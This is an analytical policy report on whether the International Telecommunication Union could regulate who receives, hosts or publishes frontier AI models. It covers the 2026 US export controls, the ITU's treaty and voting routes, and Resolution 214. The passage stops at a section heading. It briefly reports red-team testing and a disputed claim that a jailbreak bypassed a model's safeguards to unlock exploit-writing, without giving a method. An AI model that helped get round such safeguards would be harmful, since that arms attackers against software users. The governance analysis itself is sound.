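# Could the International Telecommunication Union Govern the Distribution of Frontier AI Models?

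## What governing model distribution would involve, and why the ITU comes up

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for telecommunications. It is based in Geneva and has 194 member states. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mainly in the United States and China, and those companies and their home governments largely decide who else may use them.

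That arrangement came under strain in 2026. In June the US government placed export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, and people everywhere lost access to them, most for nineteen days. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept publishing models that anyone could download and that were a few months behind the best American ones. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That body might have UN backing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The ITU is a natural candidate because it is a UN agency that already deals with technology. The question is whether it could credibly decide who may receive, host or publish the most capable models.

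### Frontier models and the ways they reach users

"Frontier" refers to the most advanced models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. A regulator has to define the word with a threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will before long cover a much broader range of models, including some from small firms that may lack the means to comply. Updating the threshold is only a partial solution, because developers make small changes to a model's weights (its learned numbers) almost weekly, and it becomes hard to tell which version passed which test. The paper instead proposes regulating the firm, including all its models and its research and safety practices. This approach suits a national government better than the ITU, whose treaties place duties on states.

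The US government chose a threshold that it can change at will. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. This keeps the threshold from going out of date, but only the US government and the developers and researchers it chooses to inform can check where the threshold is. An international body could not adopt it without seeing the tests.

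Model distribution means any way a model reaches users beyond its developer. The forms differ mainly in who holds a copy of the weights, which determines whether anyone can withdraw the model after release.

With hosted access, the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and users send requests through an app or an API (a channel by which other software can call the model). Users never hold the weights, so the developer can withdraw access quickly. In June, a US government order to suspend access reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the company announced the same day that it was removing two models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Cutting off only some users was much harder. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the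 order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. A shutdown also does not recover what users have already obtained, such as working code or answers on which someone could train another model.

Staged access uses the same systems but limits them to a chosen list of users. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to organisations it called Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was open to everybody, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explained that Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Google took a milder approach in the autumn, giving Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staged access is the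 easiest form to withdraw precisely, since the developer knows every user on the list and can remove them one at a time.

A developer can also transfer the weights to a chosen host, such as a cloud company or a foreign government, which runs the model on its own machines under a licence. Withdrawing the model then depends on the host, because the developer can end the contract and demand deletion but cannot confirm that every copy is gone. If the host keeps one, the developer has to seek a remedy in the courts of the host's country. The advantage for a regulator is that there are few parties, they can be located, and a specific file crosses a border.

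Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for download, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and change it, including by training away its safeguards. Nobody can recall them once they are published. Khawam argues that export controls can still do some good if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, and hosting companies are an obvious one. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold, so most people who want to use the model need somebody to host it. Still, a regulator that wants to control the weights themselves has to act before publication.

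### Who decides now

For most models, the developer chooses the form and date of release and the safeguards. It may invite outsiders to test the model without giving them a veto. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak (a method of bypassing the safeguards across the board), and the company launched the model.

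The US government then asserted a say in two ways. The executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to ask whether an upcoming model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

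*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two new features of the letter. First, the letter appeared to treat a model itself as a controlled technology, whereas a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only the weights. Second, it treated remote access as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. An international regulator would also have to address from the start whether a model crosses a border when only its answers do, a question governments have not settled.

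The parties also disagreed about the facts. Press reports traced the letter to a US company's warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards that unlocked the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly every new release, though it supported giving government the power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process. No neutral tester assessed the competing claims, which is perhaps the best practical argument for having an international one.

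Washington reversed itself in steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had cleared the model for US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its new GPT-5.6 models to a limited number of vetted entities. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, the German broadcaster DW reported, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A senior Commerce official later told Congress that the controls had not gone through interagency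 review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The voluntary framework is harder to assess because the administration has kept it private. The text was reportedly finished in early August. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary in name only. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does bar such sharing, an international body would need Washington's consent even to examine an American model.

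Chinese developers that publish weights are the third set of deciders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the US framework leaves out open models. The main existing scheme therefore does not cover the form of distribution that nobody can reverse. Publishing can make business sense. It spreads Moonshot's model far beyond the company's own computers and helps Moonshot compete with American rivals that keep their weights private. According to a commentary in Lawfare, officials in Washington have talked of sanctions, and some want to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

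Many governments would side with the letter. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI advised countries that they need not depend on frontier models, since they can also adapt open-weight models to local needs or build narrower systems themselves (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). A rule against publishing capable weights would eventually remove the first option. Most ITU members have no frontier developer of their own and would negotiate as prospective users.

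### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting access to a closed model matters only until a comparable open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting back to the first day a public closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

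The closed model that Ergo matched, 177 days late, was Fable 5, which the US government had judged in June to be too risky for any foreigner to use without a licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored higher still. So less than five months after that decision, foreigners could download a model with a better general score than Fable 5's.

The government was worried about cyber skills, though, where the gap is wider than in general capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, but cautioned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the gap in general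 capability had averaged four months since the start of the year.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which pooled 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers can tune models to questions they have seen. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer than any of these estimates.

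By these estimates, a restriction would be useful for somewhere between three and ten months. Even that delay would help if the banks, hospitals and software makers that defend systems got a model first, because they could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. This was the purpose of the trusted-partner scheme. But the ITU's highest decision-making meeting, the Plenipotentiary Conference, takes place every four years, so it could not rule on models one at a time. It would have to agree standing rules in advance and leave permanent staff to apply them.

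The gap is also short partly because a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish models close to the best they have. A regime that included these companies could lengthen the gap. Without them, it would mostly restrict access to American products for a few months at a time.

### The ITU and the case for considering it

Twenty European states founded the ITU on 17 May 1865 because telegrams could not cross borders directly. A clerk had to copy out a message from Paris to Berlin by hand at each frontier before it could be sent on. Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, uses this history in CircleID's *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?* to argue that the union arose more from practical need than from idealism.

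The organisation now works through three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, the Telecommunication Standardization Sector writes technical standards, and the Telecommunication Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks. Companies can pay a fee to join as Sector Members, which lets them take part in the technical work but not vote at treaty conferences.

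Governments act through the ITU using three kinds of instrument, which differ greatly in legal force. A treaty binds the states that accept it. ITU treaties include the Radio Regulations, which govern frequencies and orbits, and the International Telecommunication Regulations, which cover cross-border services. Members split over revising the latter in 2012. A resolution, such as Resolution 214 on AI, is a decision by an ITU conference that mostly directs the union's own work. A Recommendation is a technical standard, which is voluntary unless a state writes it into its own law. A rule on who may receive a model would have to be a treaty, or something a treaty makes binding, since otherwise any government could ignore it. The ITU's work on AI has so far produced resolutions and Recommendations.

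The first argument for the ITU is its membership, which includes the United States, China and almost every other country where a company might host a model or a user might want one. A new organisation would take years to build a comparable membership. The ITU also has engineers on its staff and in its study groups. It has long helped states share the radio spectrum, where signals cross borders whatever states do and a transmitter in one country can drown out a broadcast in the next.

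Kurbalija also argues that a crisis can quickly force governments to accept rules that had seemed unthinkable. The United States, he writes, resisted international radio rules for a decade, then accepted them within months of the loss of the *Titanic*. He expects AI to cause a similar crisis before long. He may be right, but such a crisis would help any institution that had draft rules ready, not the ITU in particular.

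The ITU also already works on AI. In July 2026, at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, it announced a focus group on keeping AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). It has a Recommendation on testing large AI models. An AI for Good Global Commission was launched at the same summit, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the commission's task is to widen access and build trust, it has no power to make rules, and neither the US nor the Chinese government sits on it.

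At the summit Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said that truly binding global frameworks for AI are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. His assessment weakens the case for having the ITU run such a framework, though the political climate could change.

### What people have proposed

Formal proposals for the ITU to govern model distribution on its own are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which allows that either existing or new bodies could fill the roles it describes. It sets out four types of institution, including a commission to build scientific consensus and an agency to set and enforce rules. It lists the ITU among existing efforts in science and technology, alongside the G7 and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). Under rule-making and enforcement, it lists only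 the standards bodies ISO and IEC and export controls on semiconductors.

Writers who want an enforcer have tended to look to nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes its models from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons. It adds national regulation and a US-led partnership of allies. The preference for nuclear models is understandable because the atomic agency has inspectors and deals with something that, like frontier AI, a few states have and others want. The idea that the ITU could regulate distribution is therefore mostly inferred from what the union does in other areas.

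### Six jobs and a test of credibility

Whoever took on the task, the ITU or another body, would have six jobs to do, roughly in this order.

1. It would need a mandate. Governments would have to agree that model distribution is the body's business, which for the ITU means stretching a remit that covers telecommunications.
2. It would have to get states to agree binding rules on which forms of distribution need permission, who gives it, and what a state must do when a company on its territory goes ahead without it.
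3. Someone would have to write the tests that place a model inside or outside the rules, and rewrite them as fast as the models change. The quarrel over Fable 5 shows how much hangs on this, since the two sides looked at one jailbreak and drew opposite conclusions.
4. It would keep a register of permissions, with the names of those who hold copies of the weights. For staged access and licensed transfer that is a manageable list. For open weights the register could record the date of publication and very little after that.
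5. It would have to detect breaches and answer them. A hosted service is visible to anyone who can connect to it, while a secret copy on a private server may be visible to nobody.
6. It would have to resist capture, meaning the bending of its decisions towards the interests of one state, company or group that it is supposed to regulate or serve.

A regulator could nominally do all six and still change nothing, so "credible" here means that four conditions hold together: the states that hold the models take part, the rules bind them, others can see breaches, and no single party controls the result. The first condition matters a great deal because open models are not far behind closed ones. If China stayed out, its developers could publish within months what the regulator was withholding, and if the United States stayed out, there would be little at the frontier to regulate.

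The June 2026 export controls do well on the middle two conditions. Anthropic complied on the day the letter arrived, and anyone with an account could see that the models were no longer available. The controls fail on the last condition because a single government department imposed them without review by other agencies and lifted them when it chose. An international body would need controls that are just as forceful, but with more than one party making the decision.

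## Getting a mandate: membership, votes and the dispute over the ITU's AI resolution

A UN agency may act only for the purposes its members have agreed on. The ITU's members recorded their agreement in two treaties, a short Constitution and a longer Convention with the working details. Article 1 of the Constitution lists the union's purposes, such as improving telecommunications of all kinds and spreading the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to everyone, but the list does not include AI.

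A lawyer who wanted to fit model distribution into that list would probably start with the definitions in the Constitution's annex. Telecommunication there means any transmission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. The drafters meant "intelligence" in its old sense of news, so the word doesn't help the lawyer's case. But model weights sent across a border by cable are signals on a wire, and so are a chatbot's answers. The same reading would also cover films, bank transfers and everything else online, and ITU members have never treated the union as a regulator of films or banks. They let it set rules for how signals travel but mostly decide for themselves what may be sent. Article 34 reserves each state's right to cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security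 or break its laws.

Article 6 raises a different problem, because it obliges states to impose the ITU's rules only on "operating agencies", meaning companies that run installations for international telecommunication services, or installations that can interfere with other countries' radio. This covers phone companies but, on any ordinary reading, not a company that trains a model and serves it from a data centre. A state could therefore fully comply with the present treaties without restricting what its AI developers publish.

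To give the ITU authority over developers, its members would have to amend its Constitution or write a separate treaty. Easier routes would give it much less power.

### How the members decide

Article 3 of the Constitution gives every member state one vote, so Tuvalu's counts as much as China's. Under Article 28, a state loses its vote if it falls about two years behind with its dues.

The Plenipotentiary Conference sets general policy, adopts the budget limits and can amend both treaties. About 2,900 people attend for three weeks, according to the ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026). A proposal goes first to a committee. Editors then align the six language versions, and the text normally passes through two readings in plenary. The draft timetable for Doha gave the working group on public-policy questions, whose subjects include the internet, about eighteen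 hours. That is enough time to revise a resolution if the delegations have already done most of the bargaining at home, but very little for designing a regulator.

Between conferences, a Council of 48 states acts as the governing body. The Convention caps the Council at a quarter of the membership, which is 194 states. Article 10 of the Constitution lets the Council act for the conference, but only within the powers the conference delegates to it. The Council could not create a rule containing a testing threshold, but it meets every year, so it could plausibly keep the threshold up to date if the members had already agreed on such a rule.

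Sector Members may attend the conference without a vote, and they pay a fee of 7,991.60 Swiss francs unless they are exempt. The ITU does not invite its academic members. Companies have more influence in the technical sectors, because Article 3 lets Sector Members take part in adopting Recommendations. An AI developer that joined could therefore help write a test for models, but it would have to rely on its government when Member States decided whether anyone must use the test.

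The ITU's rules of procedure allow a vote on any proposal, and members elect the union's officials by ballot. On most other matters, chairs look for a text that nobody objects to, because an outvoted state can decline to ratify a treaty or ignore a standard. Winning a vote achieves little if the states that must carry out the decision oppose it. Members relearned this in Dubai in 2012, when they split over the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs).

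Consensus is slow, though. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that members at the ITU's 2025 development conference needed 12 formal sessions over more than ten days to agree a resolution on AI. That resolution mainly directs the ITU to give poorer countries technical help and training. Consensus also gives a determined objector more influence than its single vote would, but if it rejects everything, the others soon draft without it. *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns the US government of this, adding that "A vote of one does not win at the ITU."

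States that dislike part of a treaty can also make a reservation, a formal statement that they accept the treaty without some of its terms. Under Article 32B of the Convention, a delegation declares at the conference that it keeps the right to make reservations, and its government can then make them until it deposits its ratification. Delegations routinely also declare that they may take whatever measures they think necessary if other members fail to comply. In a treaty on model distribution, a state might accept the duty to register releases but exclude any model its armed forces use, or keep for itself the decision on which models count as frontier models. International law does not allow reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, but the ITU has no judge with automatic authority to decide when one does, because the protocol on compulsory settlement of disputes is optional.

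### The legal routes

| Route | Majority needed | Must states ratify? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Constitution (Article 55) | Two-thirds of accredited delegations with a vote | Yes | States that ratify |
| Amend the Convention (Article 42 of the Convention) | More than half of accredited delegations with a vote | Yes | States that ratify |
| Revise the ITRs (Articles 25 and 54 of the Constitution) | More than half of delegations voting for or against | They must consent, by ratifying or by notifying the ITU | States that consent |
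| Write a new treaty | Usually two-thirds of states present and voting | Yes | States that join |
| Pass a Plenipotentiary resolution (Article 8 of the Constitution) | More than half of delegations voting for or against | No | The ITU's own bodies and staff |
| Ask through the UN General Assembly | More than half of members voting, or two-thirds on important questions | No | Nobody; the ITU considers the request |

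Amending the Constitution is the most complete route, since it could add AI to the purposes in Article 1 and developers to the companies that Article 6 covers. It is also slow. A state must submit its amendment eight months before the conference opens, which for Doha meant 9 March 2026. States must ratify all the amendments that pass or none of them. The amendments take effect on a date the conference sets, and only among the states that have ratified by then. In the United States, ratification would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The three conferences before Doha did not amend either treaty.

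The next ordinary conference is due in 2030. Article 8 allows an extraordinary one before then if two-thirds of the member states (130 of 194) ask for it.

Amending the Convention takes only a simple majority, but it would do little to expand the ITU's mandate, because the Constitution prevails wherever the two conflict (Article 4 of the Constitution). An amended Convention could set out how the ITU runs a register of models, but it could not give the ITU the purpose of regulating them.

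The ITRs are subordinate to the Constitution in the same way, and a world conference can rewrite them. A revision binds the states that consent to it, but Article 54 unusually treats a state as having consented if it signs, has not objected to applying the revision provisionally, and says nothing more for three years. A state that refused to sign would not be bound. The ITRs are poorly suited to rules on models anyway, because people reach a hosted model over a telecommunication service, but the model is not itself one.

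States could instead negotiate a new treaty and give the ITU a role in running it. They could then choose their own definitions, voting rules and conditions for entry into force. They might, for example, require both the United States and China to ratify the treaty before it takes effect, so that it would not bind only countries without frontier developers. But that condition could keep it from ever starting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. A new treaty also weakens the case for choosing the ITU, because the union's near-universal membership would not carry over. The ITU would mostly contribute offices, engineers and experience.

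A Plenipotentiary resolution is far quicker. On 26 November 2026 the ITU announced the conference's first resolution on lunar communications, so members can take up a new subject within one meeting. But lunar communications still involve radio, which the ITU already covers. Article 8 allows the conference to set policies for the purposes in Article 1 and to deal with other "telecommunication questions". A resolution cannot impose duties on states beyond those in the treaties.

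The remaining route starts at the UN General Assembly, which makes recommendations under the UN Charter. The ITU's own governing bodies decide what to do with them. This route works well for modest tasks. For example, the Assembly's Resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU now helps run the secretariat of both, alongside UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN's technology office, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026).

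The Assembly can also act over American objections. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). It could do so because the panel only advises and can therefore work without American help. If the Assembly asked the ITU to license models, the union would need a treaty change before it could agree.

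### Counting votes with 179 states

Suppose all 179 member states that took part in the Doha conference had a vote, and one had proposed amending the Constitution to cover model distribution.

Two-thirds of 179 is 119.3, so the amendment would need 120 votes. The threshold counts every accredited delegation with a vote, so 60 delegations could block the amendment by voting no, abstaining or missing the vote. An amendment to the Convention would need 90 votes. A resolution is easier to pass because only votes for and against count. If 59 delegations abstained, 61 of the other 120 could carry it.

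In March, on the last day for submitting constitutional amendments, the United States proposed leaving both treaties entirely unchanged. The African Telecommunication Union's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) took the same position on the same day, with endorsements from 21 states including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Morocco. Together that makes 22 states, more than a third of the 60 votes needed to block an amendment. Opening positions do not commit anyone's vote, and the African states were not taking a stand on AI. Still, a campaign to amend the Constitution would begin with many governments preferring to leave it unchanged.

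If the amendment passed with 120 votes, but the United States and China voted no and did not ratify, it would still be valid, because two votes fall far short of a block. It would oblige 120 states to require a permit before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model. A company in California or Beijing could still publish, because its government would have made no promise. The 120 states could forbid their own cloud companies to host the model and tell network operators to block the download. Article 34 already lets each of them cut off traffic that breaks its laws, so the treaty would add an obligation to do it together.

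That contribution could matter, because the largest open models need a commercial host, and a rule covering most of the world's hosts outside two countries would shrink a developer's market. But the rule's effect would depend on how much computing power the 120 states had, and ITU votes aren't weighted by computing power. Thirty states with large data centres could restrict distribution more than 120 states without them, even though the 120 would win the vote.

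Among 120 states that are prospective users of frontier models, a majority for a right of access is easier to imagine than one for withholding weights. Such a right would need the agreement of the countries that host the developers, and they would have no reason to ratify it unless they got something in return. The obvious bargain is access for poorer states in exchange for their help in keeping dangerous models from spreading, roughly what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered with civil nuclear technology. The ITU suits that bargain because both groups are already members.

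### What Resolution 214 allows

The ITU's present mandate on AI is much smaller, and the United States helped to write it. In September 2022 the American and Canadian governments submitted a draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). "ICTs" are information and communication technologies. The European regional group, CEPT, had submitted its own draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), in August.

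At the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, delegates merged the drafts. The ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists seven versions, dated from 1 to 6 October. The conference adopted the result as Resolution 214. USCIB, which represents American business abroad, listed AI among the subjects of keen interest to its members and wrote that business supported many of the Bucharest resolutions.

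Under the adopted text, the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the union must act "within its mandate and core competencies". It is to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications, including studies, information-sharing and training on how AI can make networks more efficient, and to foster networks on which people can deploy AI. The Secretary-General must coordinate this work, cooperate with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development, and report to the Council every year.

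The ITU's AI resolution does not contain the words "governance", "safety" or "risk". It attributes the AI guidelines and principles it mentions to other organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and the joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It gives the ITU no authority to test a model or to decide who may have one.

In practice, the resolution has covered a wide range of work. An internal review had counted more than 100 AI activities at the ITU by the end of 2025, according to the Secretary-General's March 2026 report to the Council. Some, such as standards for AI in mobile networks, are close to telecommunications. But the union is also helping to build an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, and it plans AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in five African countries.

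Several ITU activities already touch on governance. The union runs a course in which officials draft five-year AI governance plans for their countries, and people from 33 countries attended the first session in October 2025. With UNESCO, it leads a working group of more than 60 UN bodies whose output includes ethical principles for AI and a white paper on AI governance. The Secretary-General's report cites a combination of ITU and UN resolutions as the basis for all this work. That is a fair argument, since Resolution 214 tells the union to work with other agencies on AI for development.

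People who would like the ITU to do more can argue from this record that its role can grow without a treaty, since its members gave it a narrow mandate and then accepted a broad programme. A government that distrusts the union can conclude from the same record that only an explicit prohibition will hold it back. However, the growth has all been in training, advice, events and voluntary standards, none of which obliges a state or a company to do anything. A regulator of distribution would have to impose binding obligations.

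### Washington stays in and asks for less

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The ITU was not on the list. The Associated Press reported that officials wanted to build up American influence in standard-setting agencies where China competes, and named the ITU as one of them.

The United States stayed in the ITU without seeking a stronger union. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), dated 9 March, argued against amending the Constitution and Convention because the present text was clear and flexible enough and members could change the union's policies more efficiently by revising resolutions. This is a good practical argument, since resolutions need no ratification and a later conference can correct them. But the position also rules out the only change within the ITU's own treaties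 that could make it a regulator of developers.

In October the US government tried to narrow the union's work through a proposal on Resolution 214. The other five proposals on the resolution came from the African Telecommunication Union, CEPT, Australia, the Arab states, and China together with India and Viet Nam. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, written a week before the conference, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski called those five modest.

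By contrast, he said the American text would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the ITU's public list of the American documents, shows that the union posted the text on 25 October, only fifteen days before the opening.

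The change of words almost certainly comes from domestic policy. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That deadline fell on 28 November, the day after the Doha conference closed, so American delegates were asking other governments to adopt the term before a draft definition was due at home.

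The wording would have made an ITU mandate ambiguous. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some American agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The edit would change nothing of substance if the word were read as the American government uses it. If it were read as developers use it, the resolution would make the ITU responsible for the role of superhuman machines in telecommunications but would not cover the software that predicts traffic on a mobile network.

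The prohibition matters more. Taken literally, it would end the governance course and probably the ITU's part in the UN's ethical principles. It would also put the union in a difficult position over the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where it is acting at the General Assembly's request. Because the Plenipotentiary Conference is the ITU's supreme body and the Assembly can only recommend, the conference could instruct the union to decline such requests. So a majority in Doha could have blocked the General Assembly route at least until the next conference, without amending any treaty.

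There are respectable reasons for wanting this ban. The UN already has UNESCO for ethics, rich countries have the OECD, and ISO and IEC write management standards for AI, so the ITU risks duplicating their work with less expertise. A government might also fear that states which favour tight control of information would use a technical agency to spread their rules. But a ban on "supporting" governance is broad enough to catch useful technical work. A standard method for checking whether a model has been tampered with is a security standard, but it also helps regulators, so under the American text somebody in Geneva would have to decide whether it counted as security or as support for governance.

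China has tried to bring more of AI into the ITU through standards. It led an earlier proposal in the Asia-Pacific regional group for the ITU to develop standards on AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications, with India, Malaysia and Iran assisting, according to APT's *New Res (AI)*. This falls far short of supporting an international regulator of model releases, which would constrain Chinese developers first because they publish their weights. The two governments that matter most for distribution want different things from the ITU, and neither has asked it to control who gets a model.

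### What Doha adopted on AI

The conference ended on 27 November. The headline of the ITU's closing statement, in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*, announced that governments had achieved consensus on AI, among other subjects. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, also reported agreement on priorities that included AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists the priorities as AI standards for security and interoperability (systems from different makers working together) and technical training in developing countries. Of the 179 states present, 158 signed the Final Acts, the document that collects the conference's decisions.

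It was harder to establish what the delegates did to the wording of Resolution 214. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted them to authorised users, and CircleID reported the restriction the next day. It should be temporary, because the ITU's access policy makes a conference's output documents public and restricts only the papers that circulate during the session.

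The public evidence points towards a compromise. If the announcement of consensus is accurate, neither the United States nor the other proposers of changes lost a vote on AI. The ITU's press office, at least, still uses the term "AI", and work on AI standards continues. This evidence fits an unchanged resolution, a merged text built from the modest proposals, or a softened version of the American limits on governance work, which a press release about standards would probably omit.

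The choice among those versions affects what the ITU may study, teach and host until 2030. Any surviving form of the ban would also make it harder for the ITU to help a future regulator, for example by writing tests for it. But all six proposals were amendments to a resolution, so even the version most favorable to the ITU would not have restricted the freedom of Anthropic, Moonshot or their governments to release a model.

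## Agreeing binding rules: the 2012 split over the internet and the blocs it revealed

A regulator with a mandate would still need governments to agree on rules that bind them. ITU members last tried to write such rules for a new and contested technology, the internet, in December 2012 at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) in Dubai. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the resulting treaty, 89 signed and 55 did not, and the ITU has not brought the two groups back together. Some governments have since changed their positions on openness, but the conference is still the best evidence of how members would respond to a proposed treaty on AI models.

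### How a telephone treaty became an argument about the internet

The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), an ITU treaty, date from a 1988 conference in Melbourne. Most countries then had one telephone company, usually owned by the state. The treaty gave these companies, which it called "administrations", duties towards one another, such as agreeing on routes for international calls. It also covered payments between them. The company where a call began paid part of its charge to the company where the call ended, and because poorer countries received more calls than they made, many came to rely on the income.

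Over the next two decades governments privatised their phone companies and let in competitors, which set prices by contract. The internet developed outside the treaty. Its networks exchange traffic under private agreements, and the phone company at the receiving end earns nothing from a conversation over the internet. In 2006 the Plenipotentiary Conference passed Resolution 146, which started a review of the ITRs and led to the Dubai conference. By 2012 a revision that ignored the internet would have made little sense, but any mention of the internet raised the question of who should run it.

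Governments had already fought over that question at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, with the ITU as lead organiser. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's names and addresses, and many delegations objected that it did so under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The US refused to hand the task to an intergovernmental body. In Tunis, delegates agreed that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, but they left ICANN in place and created only an annual discussion meeting, the Internet Governance Forum. Supporters call this arrangement the multistakeholder model, because companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments.

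### What governments asked for in Dubai

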